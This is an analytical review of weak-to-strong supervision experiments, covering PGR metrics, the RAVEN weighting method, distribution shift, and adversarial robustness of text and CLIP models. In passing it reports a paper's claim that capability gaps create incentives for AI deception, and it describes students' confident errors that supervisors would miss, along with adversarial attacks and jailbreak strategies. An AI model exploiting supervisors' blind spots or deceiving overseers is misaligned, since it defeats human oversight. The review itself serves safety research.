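Yang and colleagues argue that the growth of $B$ doesn't fully explain the rise in the score, because the score grows faster than $B$ as students get stronger. An invented example shows why faster growth doesn't prove this. Suppose a student gets 1,000 items right without the conflict. The supervisor is unsure about 500 of them, and the conflict makes the student get a random 100 of those 500 wrong. If the ceiling model is confident on 30% of the 500, $B$ contains 150 items, or 15% of the total, and the score is about 0.30. If a stronger ceiling model is confident on 70% of them, $B$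 grows to 35% of the total and the score to about 0.70. The score has risen by 40 points and $B$ by only 20, although the student made the same errors.

The authors acknowledge a similar ambiguity when they compare students trained without any conflict to the ceiling model. Stronger students make more errors in $B$ there too, but the supervisor's wrong labels could explain this. The authors consider the conflict experiments better controlled because the reference is a student trained on the same weak labels. That comparison removes the errors the student would have made anyway, but it doesn't account for the difference between a correct answer held with 0.53 confidence and one held with 0.95.

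The results of two attempts to lower the score fit either interpretation. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not lower it, which Yang and colleagues take as a hint that students detect the supervisor's limits in some subtler way. But this filter also removes the hard items from training, so the student has no reason to become more confident about them. The score did fall somewhat when the supervisor trained a mid-sized model that then trained the student, as would be expected if the mid-sized model gave better labels on the hard items.

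"Blind-spot errors" would be a more accurate name. The errors are still a serious problem, because a supervisor checking the student's work would tend to miss them, whatever their cause. The stronger reading has nevertheless spread. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on monitoring negotiations between language models, takes the results to suggest that a gap in intelligence creates incentives to deceive.

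### Similar accuracy, different errors

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score that needs no ceiling model. The score is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong, giving the correct preference a probability below 0.25, while the supervisor is uncertain, giving it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

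A Llama model with three billion parameters supervised one with eight billion on two harmlessness datasets, each with 5,000 test pairs. The researchers trained each model either to imitate preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, giving four combinations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, when both models learned by imitation, the student made 2,494 errors, of which only 0.2%, about five, were blind-spot errors. When both learned by reinforcement, the student was more accurate, with 2,339 errors, but 45.7% of them, about 1,070, were blind-spot errors.

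Across all eight settings, students got between 47% and 56% of the pairs wrong, about as many as they would by guessing. The researchers scored a preference by comparing the average log-probability of the words in each answer, and this measure may not capture what the students learned about harm. The results therefore show that models with similar accuracy can make very different errors, but they are poor evidence about how often a competent student would make such errors. The share of blind-spot errors was lowest on both datasets when both models learned by imitation, but the combination with the highest share differed between the datasets. On the other dataset, the highest share was 16.2%, with a supervisor trained by imitation and a student trained by reinforcement.

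### How much a matched test can establish

It makes sense to test first on data like the training data. If a student can't beat its supervisor there, as with the Qwen models on RAIL, the problem is the weak supervision itself, and there is no gain to lose under distribution shift. A student that does beat its supervisor has learned something more useful than a copy of the labels.

In Le and colleagues' three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer is the longer one in only 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would be right up to 57%, 62% and 66% of the time without any understanding of harm. The reward models score well above that, so they must use more than length, but we can't tell from a test with the same bias how much they depend on length.

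Yang and colleagues, Osooli and colleagues, and Le and colleagues all score harmlessness by which of two existing answers the model prefers. Their experiments therefore don't measure what the model would write itself, including whether it would refuse.

Average scores can also hide large differences in how safely a model handles different kinds of request. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured how often moderation models detect harmful content in 11 harm categories. The detection rate of omni-moderation averaged about 74%, but was 38% in one category and 95% in two others. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), a small Llama model withstood 32% of roughly 2,000 prompts, but only 6% of those that used one jailbreak strategy.

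PGR inherits this problem in a specific way. If category $k$ has $n_k$ test items and a gap $g_k$ between supervisor and ceiling model, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for each category:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, g_k\, \text{PGR}_k}{\sum_k n_k\, g_k}$$

Suppose 90% of the harmful requests in a test concern fraud and 10% concern self-harm, with these safe-response rates:

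| Harm category | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 70% | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| Self-harm | 50% | 40% | 90% | −25% |
| All requests | 68% | 80.5% | 90% | 57% |

Weak supervision has left the student less safe than its supervisor on self-harm, even though the overall PGR of 57% looks respectable. Reporting each category separately would show this, but only for categories included in the test. A missing category has $n_k = 0$, so the student's behaviour there does not affect the score.

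## Experiments in which the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

The supervisors in those safety experiments labelled the kind of data they had trained on. Human raters won't always be able to do that, because some of what they have to judge will be unfamiliar as well as difficult. Jeon and colleagues had supervisors label data from a different distribution than their training data, then tested the student on data like the labelled data. Because the student had already seen examples like the test items, even if many of them had wrong labels, these experiments can't show how it would handle an attack or a harm category left out of its training data.

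### Corrupted images

In the simplest experiment, AlexNet supervised a student model, DINO ResNet50, a newer image model pretrained without labels. AlexNet was trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and then labelled photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways, such as blur, noise or frost. The finding that students did worse than their supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions comes from averaging two versions of this experiment. The student did worse than AlexNet on 6 corruptions when the researchers used AlexNet as it was, and on 14 when they reset and retrained its final layer.

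These are some of the results with the original AlexNet:

| Corruption | Supervisor | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 44% |
| Brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% | 3% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −1% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% |

Most of the negative results are only slightly below zero. The larger loss is the accuracy the student would have gained from correct labels. It could have recognized 40% of the noisy photographs if trained on correct labels, but it recognized about 5% when trained on AlexNet's labels, about the same as AlexNet.

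PGR broadly follows the supervisor's accuracy here. Noise makes AlexNet a very poor supervisor, and Burns and colleagues found on chess puzzles that very poor supervisors can produce a PGR near zero even without any shift. These results therefore don't show whether unfamiliar data do any damage beyond making more of the labels wrong.

### How RAVEN chooses between supervisors

Jeon and colleagues' remedy is a training method called RAVEN, for "robust adaptive weighting". It relies on the fact that supervisors with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ greatly in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Among supervisors trained from different random starting points, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.8 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 6.6 points on pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. The student would benefit from learning from the better supervisors, but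 there are no correct labels to show which ones those are.

The method works as follows.

1. Train several supervisors, usually three, on the same data from different random starting points.
2. Find the examples to which all the supervisors give the same answer. Train the student on these alone for the first part of training (10%, 20% or 50% of it), using the average of the supervisors' labels.
3. Bring in the remaining examples and replace the plain average with a weighted one, $\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i(x)$ is supervisor $i$'s label for example $x$. The weights $\theta_i$ start out equal and always add up to one.
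4. After each batch of examples, adjust both the student and the weights to reduce the mismatch between the student's answers and the weighted labels.

The mismatch is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and it splits into one term per supervisor:

$$L = \sum_i \theta_i C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the average mismatch between the student and supervisor $i$. For a given student, moving weight towards the supervisor with the smallest $C_i$, the one the student agrees with most, reduces $L$. The weights therefore directly reflect agreement with the student and only indirectly reflect accuracy. In their analysis, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined answer is usually close to that of the best supervisor. If so, a student that begins by imitating the combined answer will agree most with the best supervisor and give it more weight.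 Step 2 is there to stop a half-trained student from reducing the mismatch by favouring whichever supervisor happened to share its early guesses.

This reasoning fails if most of the supervisors share a bias. Suppose two of three supervisors label any politely worded request as safe and the third does not. The student first learns the majority view, so it disagrees most with the third supervisor, whose weight is then reduced. Step 2 does not prevent this, because it counts an example as easy when all three supervisors get it wrong in the same way.

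In the image experiments, where the supervisors usually differed only in their random starting points, RAVEN gave the best supervisor the highest weight in most runs. Its accuracy averaged 52.0% on three image tasks, slightly better than the 51.7% from training on the best supervisor alone, which nobody could identify without ground truth. Unfortunately, RAVEN picked the wrong supervisor in the runs where the supervisors differed most. On the wildlife pictures, the standard deviation of the supervisors' accuracy was 9.8 points in those runs and 7.1 in the others.

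### Results on images and text

The three image tasks come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. They are identifying animals in photos from automatic cameras at new locations, where the lighting, angles, backgrounds and vegetation differ; detecting tumours in tissue from new hospitals; and classifying land use in satellite images from a different period. AlexNet supervised a larger DINO model on all three. For text, small Qwen and Llama models labelled Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, and a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones.

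| Task | Supervisor | Plain student | RAVEN student | Ceiling model | Plain PGR | RAVEN PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% | 4.2% | 16.3% |
| Tumours | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% | 2.5% | 22.0% |
| Land use | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% | −1.3% | 10.1% |
| Reviews, Llama 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 10.9% | 74.6% |
| Reviews, Qwen 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 30.4% | 85.9% |
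| Reviews, Qwen 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
| Exams, Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 42.6% |
| Exams, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 17.5% | 19.0% |

The PGRs reported for the image tasks don't match those calculated from the average accuracies beside them. On the wildlife pictures, the plain student's averages give (46.8 − 43.8)/(94.8 − 43.8), or 5.9%, but the reported PGR is 4.2%. This is probably because Jeon and colleagues computed PGR separately for each of ten runs and then averaged the results. For example, if the supervisors score 40% and 50% in two runs, the students score 46% and 47%, and the ceiling model scores 95% both times, the PGRs are 10.9% and −6.7%. These average 2.1%, while the averaged accuracies give 3.0%.

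For methods with several supervisors, the formula uses the average accuracy of the individual supervisors as the weak score. But the combined labels of three supervisors are often more accurate than a typical supervisor's, so a student could beat the weak score just by copying the combined labels. When Ye and colleagues included the benefit of voting in the weak score, their PGR fell slightly. Some of RAVEN's apparent recovery may therefore come from better labels rather than from the student.

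The plain student recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap on the image tasks. The confidence term, which had worked well in the original language experiments, raised this only to 2.8%. Averaging three supervisors' labels raised it to 10.4%, and RAVEN raised it to 16.1%. The 55% improvement that Jeon and colleagues report is RAVEN's relative gain over averaging. Most of the benefit over a single supervisor came from having three of them. Learned weights without the easy start gave 14.3%, while the easy start without learned weights gave 10.7%, hardly better than plain averaging.

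On the corrupted photographs, with the retrained AlexNets, RAVEN reduced the number of corruptions on which the student did worse than its supervisor from 14 to 2. But it recovered no more than about 5% of the gap on any corruption except saturation and brightness.

The wildlife result also suggests that label accuracy doesn't fully explain how much the student recovers. The wildlife supervisors were right 43.8% of the time, about as often as AlexNet on the brightened photographs, yet the plain student recovered 4% of the gap, compared with 40% on the photographs. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Liu and colleagues' theory that unfamiliar data turn a supervisor's random errors into a consistent bias that the student learns.

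On the Amazon reviews, PGR for plain training was 10.9% with the shift and 31.0% without it for the Llama models, and 30.4% and 52.6% for Qwen 7B. PGR fell because the gap between supervisor and ceiling model was more than twice as wide under the shift, not because the students gained fewer points overall. The Llama student beat its supervisor by 0.4 points with the shift and 0.5 without, and the Qwen student by 1.4 and 0.9. The supervisors did worse on unfamiliar reviewers, and the ceiling models did better, perhaps because the shifted condition had more training examples.

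How much RAVEN improved over plain training also depended on the models. In a further comparison across model pairs, RAVEN recovered 29.8% of the gap when GPT-2 supervised Qwen 7B, compared with 29.5% for plain training.

### Helpfulness supervisors labelling harmlessness data

One experiment comes closer to safety training. Jeon and colleagues trained 0.5B Qwen reward models on human preferences about helpfulness, then had them choose the better answer in each pair from a harmlessness dataset. They trained a 7B Qwen model on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In the condition without a shift, the supervisors had learned from harmlessness data too. Both conditions were tested on 1,000 harmlessness prompts.

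The score was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the trained model's answer more harmless than a reference answer. The reference was apparently the answer that human annotators had preferred, although one passage in the paper describes it as the model's own answer before training.

| Model or training method | Win rate with shift | PGR | Win rate without shift | PGR |
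|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 59.82% | | 59.82% | |
| Plain training, one supervisor | 61.38% | 21.8% | 61.49% | 23.3% |
| Plain average of three supervisors | 62.73% | 40.6% | 61.43% | 22.5% |
| Bayesian combination of three | 61.41% | 22.2% | 62.83% | 42.0% |
| RAVEN | 64.04% | 58.9% | 63.60% | 52.8% |
| Ceiling model | 66.98% | | 66.98% | |

There are several reasons to doubt the apparent finding that the shift barely hurt plain training and even helped RAVEN, though it would be encouraging for safety if true.

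The biggest confound is that the shifted condition had three times as many training examples, which Jeon and colleagues give as the reason for its higher scores. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (Bernardelle and Demartini, 2024) reports that a similar-sized model trained with DPO generally improved with more preference data, though unevenly. Its labels didn't come from a weak supervisor and its test measured general quality, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the extra examples could easily have hidden a loss from the shift. A fair test would give both conditions the same number of examples.

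The supervisor's win rate is also identical in both conditions, and so is the ceiling model's. This is odd, since the supervisors learned from different data and the ceiling models presumably learned from different amounts of it. If the researchers reused one condition's figures for the other, at least one set of PGRs has the wrong denominator.

The differences are also small. The PGRs of 21.8% and 23.3% differ by only 0.11 points in win rate, or about one answer in 1,000. A win rate near 60% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which equals over 20 points of PGR because the whole gap is 7.16 points. Under the shift, one of the two other methods with three supervisors gained 18 points of PGR and the other lost 20, and noise could explain both changes. RAVEN's advantage is more believable because it came first in both conditions. It also came first when supervisors were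 trained on preferences about summaries and then labelled data about human-like conversation, recovering 50% of the gap against 41% for plain training.

Better weighting may not be the reason for that advantage, since RAVEN also changes the training objective. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta_c \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta_r \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right)$$

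where $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training and $\pi_0$ its probability before training. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number for both $\beta_c$ and $\beta_r$. RAVEN sets $\beta_c$ to the weighted supervisors' probability that $y_c$ is better, and $\beta_r$ to one minus that. If the supervisors are 90% sure, training mainly raises the probability of the preferred answer and does little to the other. Jeon and colleagues tested the parts of RAVEN separately only on images, so the new objective might account for some of the gain.

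### Were the labels reversed?

Helpfulness and harmlessness data differ in subject, and the two goals also conflict on harmful requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models on one half and tested them on the other. Models trained only on helpfulness did "significantly worse than chance" at choosing the less harmful answer.

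If Jeon and colleagues' supervisors had behaved the same way, most of their labels would have been wrong. If they had chosen the less harmful answer in 35% of pairs, for example, the other 65% would have trained the student to prefer the more harmful answer, and more examples would have made this worse. RAVEN couldn't have corrected the problem, because all the supervisors had learned from helpfulness data and would mostly have been wrong on the same pairs. Yet the students' win rates rose relative to the supervisor's.

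These supervisors may have judged harmlessness better than Bai and colleagues' models did, but we can't tell because Jeon and colleagues don't report how many of the harmlessness labels were correct. They also don't report the 7B model's win rate before this training. If the model already beat the annotators' preferred answers about 61% of the time, plain training may have changed very little, and the recovered 22% would mostly reflect the difference between a large model and a small one.

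### GPT-4o as the judge of harmlessness

The win rate is a rough measure. Jeon and colleagues took their judging instructions from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But that comparison used summaries of forum posts, and judging harm is a different task. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked GPT-4o which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe. It matched the majority of human annotators 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on self-harm.

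Running the same comparison twice changed GPT-4o's overall win rate by 0.6 points. That is more than five times the difference between plain training with and without the shift, and would change PGR by about 8 points here. The choice of judge can also matter. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice in areas such as finance unsafe, while the other five were much more lenient. The judges agreed more on violence and other obvious harms.

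GPT-4o also favours answers that sound like refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of one model's answers and left the rest unchanged, so an answer could apologize and then fulfil the harmful request. This moved the win rate by 13 points on average, nearly twice the gap between supervisor and ceiling model in the harmlessness experiment. Swapping the order of the answers had a similarly large effect, but Jeon and colleagues guarded against that by randomizing the order. They did not control for apologies, which harmlessness training tends to make more common.

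## Experiments on altered and adversarial test inputs

Jeon and colleagues changed the data that the supervisor had to label, then tested the student on the same kind of data. Other researchers have instead changed the test inputs, by rewriting sentences or making small adversarial changes to photographs. Their models only classify these inputs and never have to refuse a harmful request. These researchers usually measure *robust accuracy*, the share of altered inputs that a model still labels correctly.

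### Restyled and adversarial text

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can acquire robustness, fairness and privacy from a supervisor that has them. In their main experiments, a 14-million-parameter language model supervised a 410-million-parameter one. Both came from Pythia, a family of open models, and are tiny by current standards.

The robustness tests used two datasets. The first contains sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, rewritten in another style without changing their meaning. Some rewrites replace words with Shakespearean equivalents. The models were trained only on ordinary sentences, so the styles were new to all of them. The training data also excluded the originals of the rewritten sentences.

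The second dataset, AdvGLUE++, covers six language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Five attack programs produced its altered texts. For example, TextBugger introduces typos, and BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to find substitute words that suit the context but mislead a classifier. The reported accuracy is averaged over all the tasks and programs.

To test fairness, the researchers had the models predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured the difference in how often the models predicted yes for men and for women. To test privacy, they gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

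Each property has its own form of extra training. For adversarial text, the model trains on altered texts as well as originals, and minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), y)$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3. For restyled text, they added a little random noise to the numbers that represent each word, so the model practised on blurred inputs but never on a restyled sentence. For fairness, they added the term $\lambda(a-\bar{a})f(x)$, where $a$ records the person's sex as 0 or 1 and $\bar{a}$ is its average, which penalizes predictions that vary with sex. For privacy, they used differentially private training, which caps the influence of each example and adds noise to every update.

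The experiments covered three regimes: no extra training, extra training for the supervisor only, and extra training for both models. The table shows where the student improved on the supervisor.

| Extra training | Restyled text | Adversarial text | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

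By their definition, a "yes" requires the student to do better than the supervisor and the ceiling model to do better than the student, so the PGR could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, such as 5% or 95%.

The researchers had expected no clear pattern and were surprised that the students were robust without any extra training. When only the supervisor had extra training, the student scored 75% on restyled text, compared with the supervisor's 72%. On adversarial text, robustness training raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but no longer surpassed the supervisor. Once the student had robustness training too, it surpassed the supervisor again.

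The gains in fairness and adversarial robustness were modest, at most three percentage points, and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. On the fairness measure, three points was still a reduction of about 60%.

### How much passes through the labels

A larger model may cope better with typos and unusual vocabulary regardless of who labels its training data. This advantage could account for the entire three-point gain on restyled text, since students beat their supervisors on it even when neither had extra training.

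In the first two regimes, the student is the same large model with the same ordinary training and only the supervisor changes, so comparing the two students isolates the effect of the labels. On adversarial text, the plain supervisor scored 71% and the robust one 78%. The student scored above 71% with the plain supervisor, which it beat, and at most 78% with the robust one, which it failed to beat. The student therefore gained less than the supervisor's seven points, so some but not all of the added robustness passed through the labels.

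PGR can fall while the student improves, as it did when Ye and colleagues used voting to improve their labels, and here it could even turn negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ceiling model scores 84% and that better supervision raises the student from 76% to 77%. As the supervisor goes from 71% to 78%, PGR goes from

$$\frac{76-71}{84-71} \approx 38\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{77-78}{84-78} \approx -17\%$$

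Anyone choosing between these two training methods by PGR would pick the one with the less robust student.

Unsurprisingly, labels on ordinary text pass on little robustness. A robust supervisor and a fragile one will give most unaltered sentences the same label, so the student gets nearly the same training data from either. The label for "a dull film" doesn't show how the supervisor would have labelled the same words with a typo.

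When both models had robustness training, the student again beat the supervisor by a statistically significant margin. But this student had trained on altered texts itself, which could explain its improvement even if the supervisor's robustness contributed nothing. Testing a student with robustness training and an ordinary supervisor would show which explanation is right, but Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't include that combination.

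Their training objective may also make the student's task harder than necessary. As written, it trains the student on the supervisor's label for the altered text. A supervisor that gets 78% of the altered test texts right presumably mislabels about a fifth of the altered training texts too. Since the alterations are supposed to preserve meaning, the student could instead learn to give the altered text the supervisor's label for the original, which is more likely to be correct.

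### Larger supervisors and the confidence term

The improvement on adversarial text also depended on the supervisor's size. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, students of 410 million and one billion parameters showed no clear gain over it on adversarial text, even when both supervisor and student had robustness training. These students still improved on fairness and restyled text. The adversarial gain remained when the 14-million-parameter model supervised a much larger student, with 6.9 billion parameters. This suggests that the better supervisor, rather than the larger student, explains the lack of a clear gain.

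Pawelczyk and colleagues tentatively suggest that the strong model may be able to develop robustness without help, or that the difference in capacity may change what it learns from the labels. Another possibility is that a more robust supervisor is harder to outperform.

Adversarial distillation, in which a student learns from a robust teacher on adversarial inputs, is loosely parallel to weak supervision, though its teacher is usually the larger model. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that stronger teachers don't necessarily produce more robust image classifiers, and argues that a difference in capacity doesn't fully explain this. It emphasizes how many of the adversarial examples made against the student also fool the teacher, and its method weights training examples accordingly.

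Burns and colleagues' confidence term, which gives weight to the student's own answer, helped only at low weights. On adversarial text, Pawelczyk and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.1, and larger weights made the results worse. Burns and colleagues had used weights of up to 0.75 on language tasks, with far larger student models.

### The ceiling model and the privacy results

Robustness training lowers ordinary accuracy, so researchers have to decide how robust the ceiling model should be. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained the large model on correct labels with several values of $\lambda$, plotted ordinary accuracy against adversarial accuracy, and chose the best compromise. A developer might choose a model for use this way, but it doesn't give the highest adversarial accuracy the model could reach. In their sensitivity tests, adversarial accuracy peaked at a $\lambda$ of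 about 0.4, while ordinary accuracy fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose. A ceiling model chosen for robustness alone might score higher, which would lower every student's PGR even if the students stayed the same.

They also made this choice on the same test items they used for the final scores, which tends to inflate the chosen models' scores slightly. Because they tuned the supervisor and the student in the same way, this could raise or lower PGR.

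Privacy followed a different pattern. Without private training, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the email text and the student reproduced 45%. Training only the supervisor privately lowered these figures to 14% and 44%. Training both models privately lowered the student's figure to 26%, still nearly twice the supervisor's rate.

Privacy got worse with size because larger models memorize more of their training data. The supervisor's private training also protected only its own data, while the student learned from a separate set of emails and was tested on those. Privacy here concerns a model's relationship to its own training data, so a supervisor can't really pass it on through labels. Even the ceiling model leaked more than the supervisor, so the usual performance gap recovered (PGR) has no sensible upper reference here.

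### Adversarial changes to images

The image experiments use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and measures how similar those lists are. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "This is a photo of a cat" and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification when the model has had no training on the dataset it is classifying.

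An attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ to make the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every pixel. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the attacker can change each colour value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person wouldn't notice. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

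$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[x_i + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_i), y)\right)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error. The attacker moves every pixel a distance $\eta$ in that direction, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any pixel that has moved past the limit back within it. Since the gradient comes from the model under test, the attack is optimized against that model. Adversarial training defends a model by using the same procedure to make such pictures and training the model to label them correctly.

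In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied weak-to-strong training to models of this kind. They argue that the standard method teaches the student about ordinary pictures but typically fails to pass on robustness, because the training contains no adversarial pictures. The results on adversarial text fit this explanation, since there too the student outperformed a robust supervisor only after training on altered inputs.

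Adv-W2S adds adversarial images to the stage in which the student learns from the weak supervisor, and it needs no correct labels. The supervisor's guidance on these images is unreliable, so the method makes two corrections. *Alignment re-weighting* adjusts how much weight the student gives to different parts of the guidance, and *source guidance refinement* improves the guidance itself.

In *Text as Partial Constraint*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later tested Adv-W2S alongside their own method, TPC, which trains on several captions for each picture. The other methods in the table are forms of adversarial training that don't rely on a weaker supervisor. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a stated limit of 2/255. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives attacked accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy.

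| Model | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked | 14 other datasets, ordinary | 14 other datasets, attacked | Share kept on the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 80.0% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 43.3% | 70% |
| PMG-AFT | 77.8% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 45.7% | 71% |
| FARE | 73.0% | 43.6% | 65.5% | 43.0% | 66% |
| TGA-ZSR | 80.3% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 45.2% | 73% |
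| Adv-W2S | 75.8% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 48.4% | 70% |
| TPC | 81.4% | 64.1% | 76.2% | 52.0% | 68% |

On ImageNet, Adv-W2S is less robust than three of the four older methods, but on the 14 other datasets it beats all four. The last column suggests that this advantage under distribution shift has little to do with resisting attacks. AutoAttack destroyed about 30% of the correct answers from Adv-W2S and about the same share from TeCoA. Adv-W2S finished five points ahead because it started seven points ahead on ordinary pictures. The higher final accuracy is still useful to a user, but it's better evidence that the method preserves general knowledge than that it makes the student unusually hard to attack.

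PGR cannot be calculated from these figures because Yu and colleagues give no score for the weak supervisor or a ceiling model. The paper also has two discrepancies. They credit Adv-W2S to the researchers who developed FARE, but this is probably a citation error, since the two methods have separate rows and quite different scores. More seriously, the appendix gives the default attack limit as 4/255 rather than 2/255, and the larger limit would produce much lower scores for the same models.

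### What a larger model brings anyway

To credit a student's robustness to weak supervision, one needs to know how much robustness comes with size alone. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, applied five adversarial training methods to a smaller and a larger CLIP model. None of the methods uses labels from a weaker model. These are the average accuracies over 15 datasets with a limit of 1/255, from the smaller model to the larger:

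| Method | Ordinary pictures | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% → 66.4% | 38.9% → 42.9% | 37.6% → 38.4% |
| PMG-FT | 57.4% → 67.1% | 39.7% → 43.6% | 38.1% → 38.9% |
| FARE | 59.7% → 67.7% | 37.9% → 43.2% | 37.2% → 39.6% |
| AoS | 61.7% → 68.4% | 43.9% → 45.8% | 42.2% → 43.5% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 62.1% → 68.4% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 42.7% → 44.3% |

The larger model gained between 6 and 14 points on ordinary images, between 2 and 5 under PGD, and only about 1 or 2 under AutoAttack. If a weakly supervised student beats a smaller supervisor by a point or two under a strong attack, its larger size alone may therefore explain the gain.

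How much a larger model appears to help also depends on the strength of the attack. With TeCoA, the larger model was four points better under PGD but less than one point better under AutoAttack. A PGR calculated under a weak attack could mostly measure general ability. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' main experiments, the students were 29 times as large as their supervisors and gained at most three points on adversarial text. Text models may benefit from size differently, but it is hard to attribute such a small gain to the labels without a direct control.

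### Fixed and optimized attacks

The text and image experiments also differ in whether the attacks were made for the model being tested. AdvGLUE++ is a fixed set of attack texts that the five programs had produced before Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their models, so nobody optimized them against the student. The restyled sentences are also fixed and don't target any particular model. In the image comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues in 2026, the attacker made new images for each model tested.

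How robust a model appears can depend heavily on whether the attack was made against that model or another one. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* that ordinary CLIP, without any adversarial training, has some resistance to adversarial images made with another model. Yet in Yu and colleagues' comparison, an attack on ordinary CLIP itself reduced its ImageNet accuracy to zero. The untrained students in the text experiments could have the same weakness, and may have beaten their supervisors partly because the texts were made to fool other models.

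AdvGLUE++ is also an easier test for models with robustness training. Pawelczyk and colleagues split the dataset at random, with 40% for training the supervisor, 40% for the supervisor to label and 20% for the test. The same five programs therefore produced the altered texts in training and in the test, and different alterations of one sentence could have ended up in both. A model can do well by learning the changes these programs typically make, such as swapping letters within a word.

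Robustness to familiar attacks often doesn't extend to new ones. Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to withstand attacks on specific categories, such as "horse" and "zebra", by attacking the broader category "equine". The older methods did poorly. Scores also fell when attacks could make larger changes. TeCoA, trained with a limit of 1/255, averaged 39% under PGD at that limit, 25% at 2/255 and 8% at 4/255. The supervisor's 78% on AdvGLUE++ applies to five known attack programs, and an attacker who could try new alterations on the model itself would probably push it lower.

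## Tests on benchmarks and harm categories left out of training

The altered texts and images in those experiments still belonged to familiar tasks. A deployed model will also receive plainly worded requests for kinds of harm that its training data never covered. Researchers can simulate this with a *leave-one-category-out* test. *LOKI* (2025), a paper on finding scam websites through the search queries that lead to them, used this test with five categories of scam. The researchers trained a classifier on queries from four categories, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each had been the test category once.

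For safety behaviour under weak supervision, the procedure would be:

1. Sort the harmful requests into harm categories and remove one category, such as self-harm, from the data that the supervisor labels.
2. Train the strong student on the supervisor's labels for everything else.
3. Test the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the removed category, along with harmless requests on the same subject.
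4. Return that category to the training data, remove the next one, and continue until every category has had its turn.

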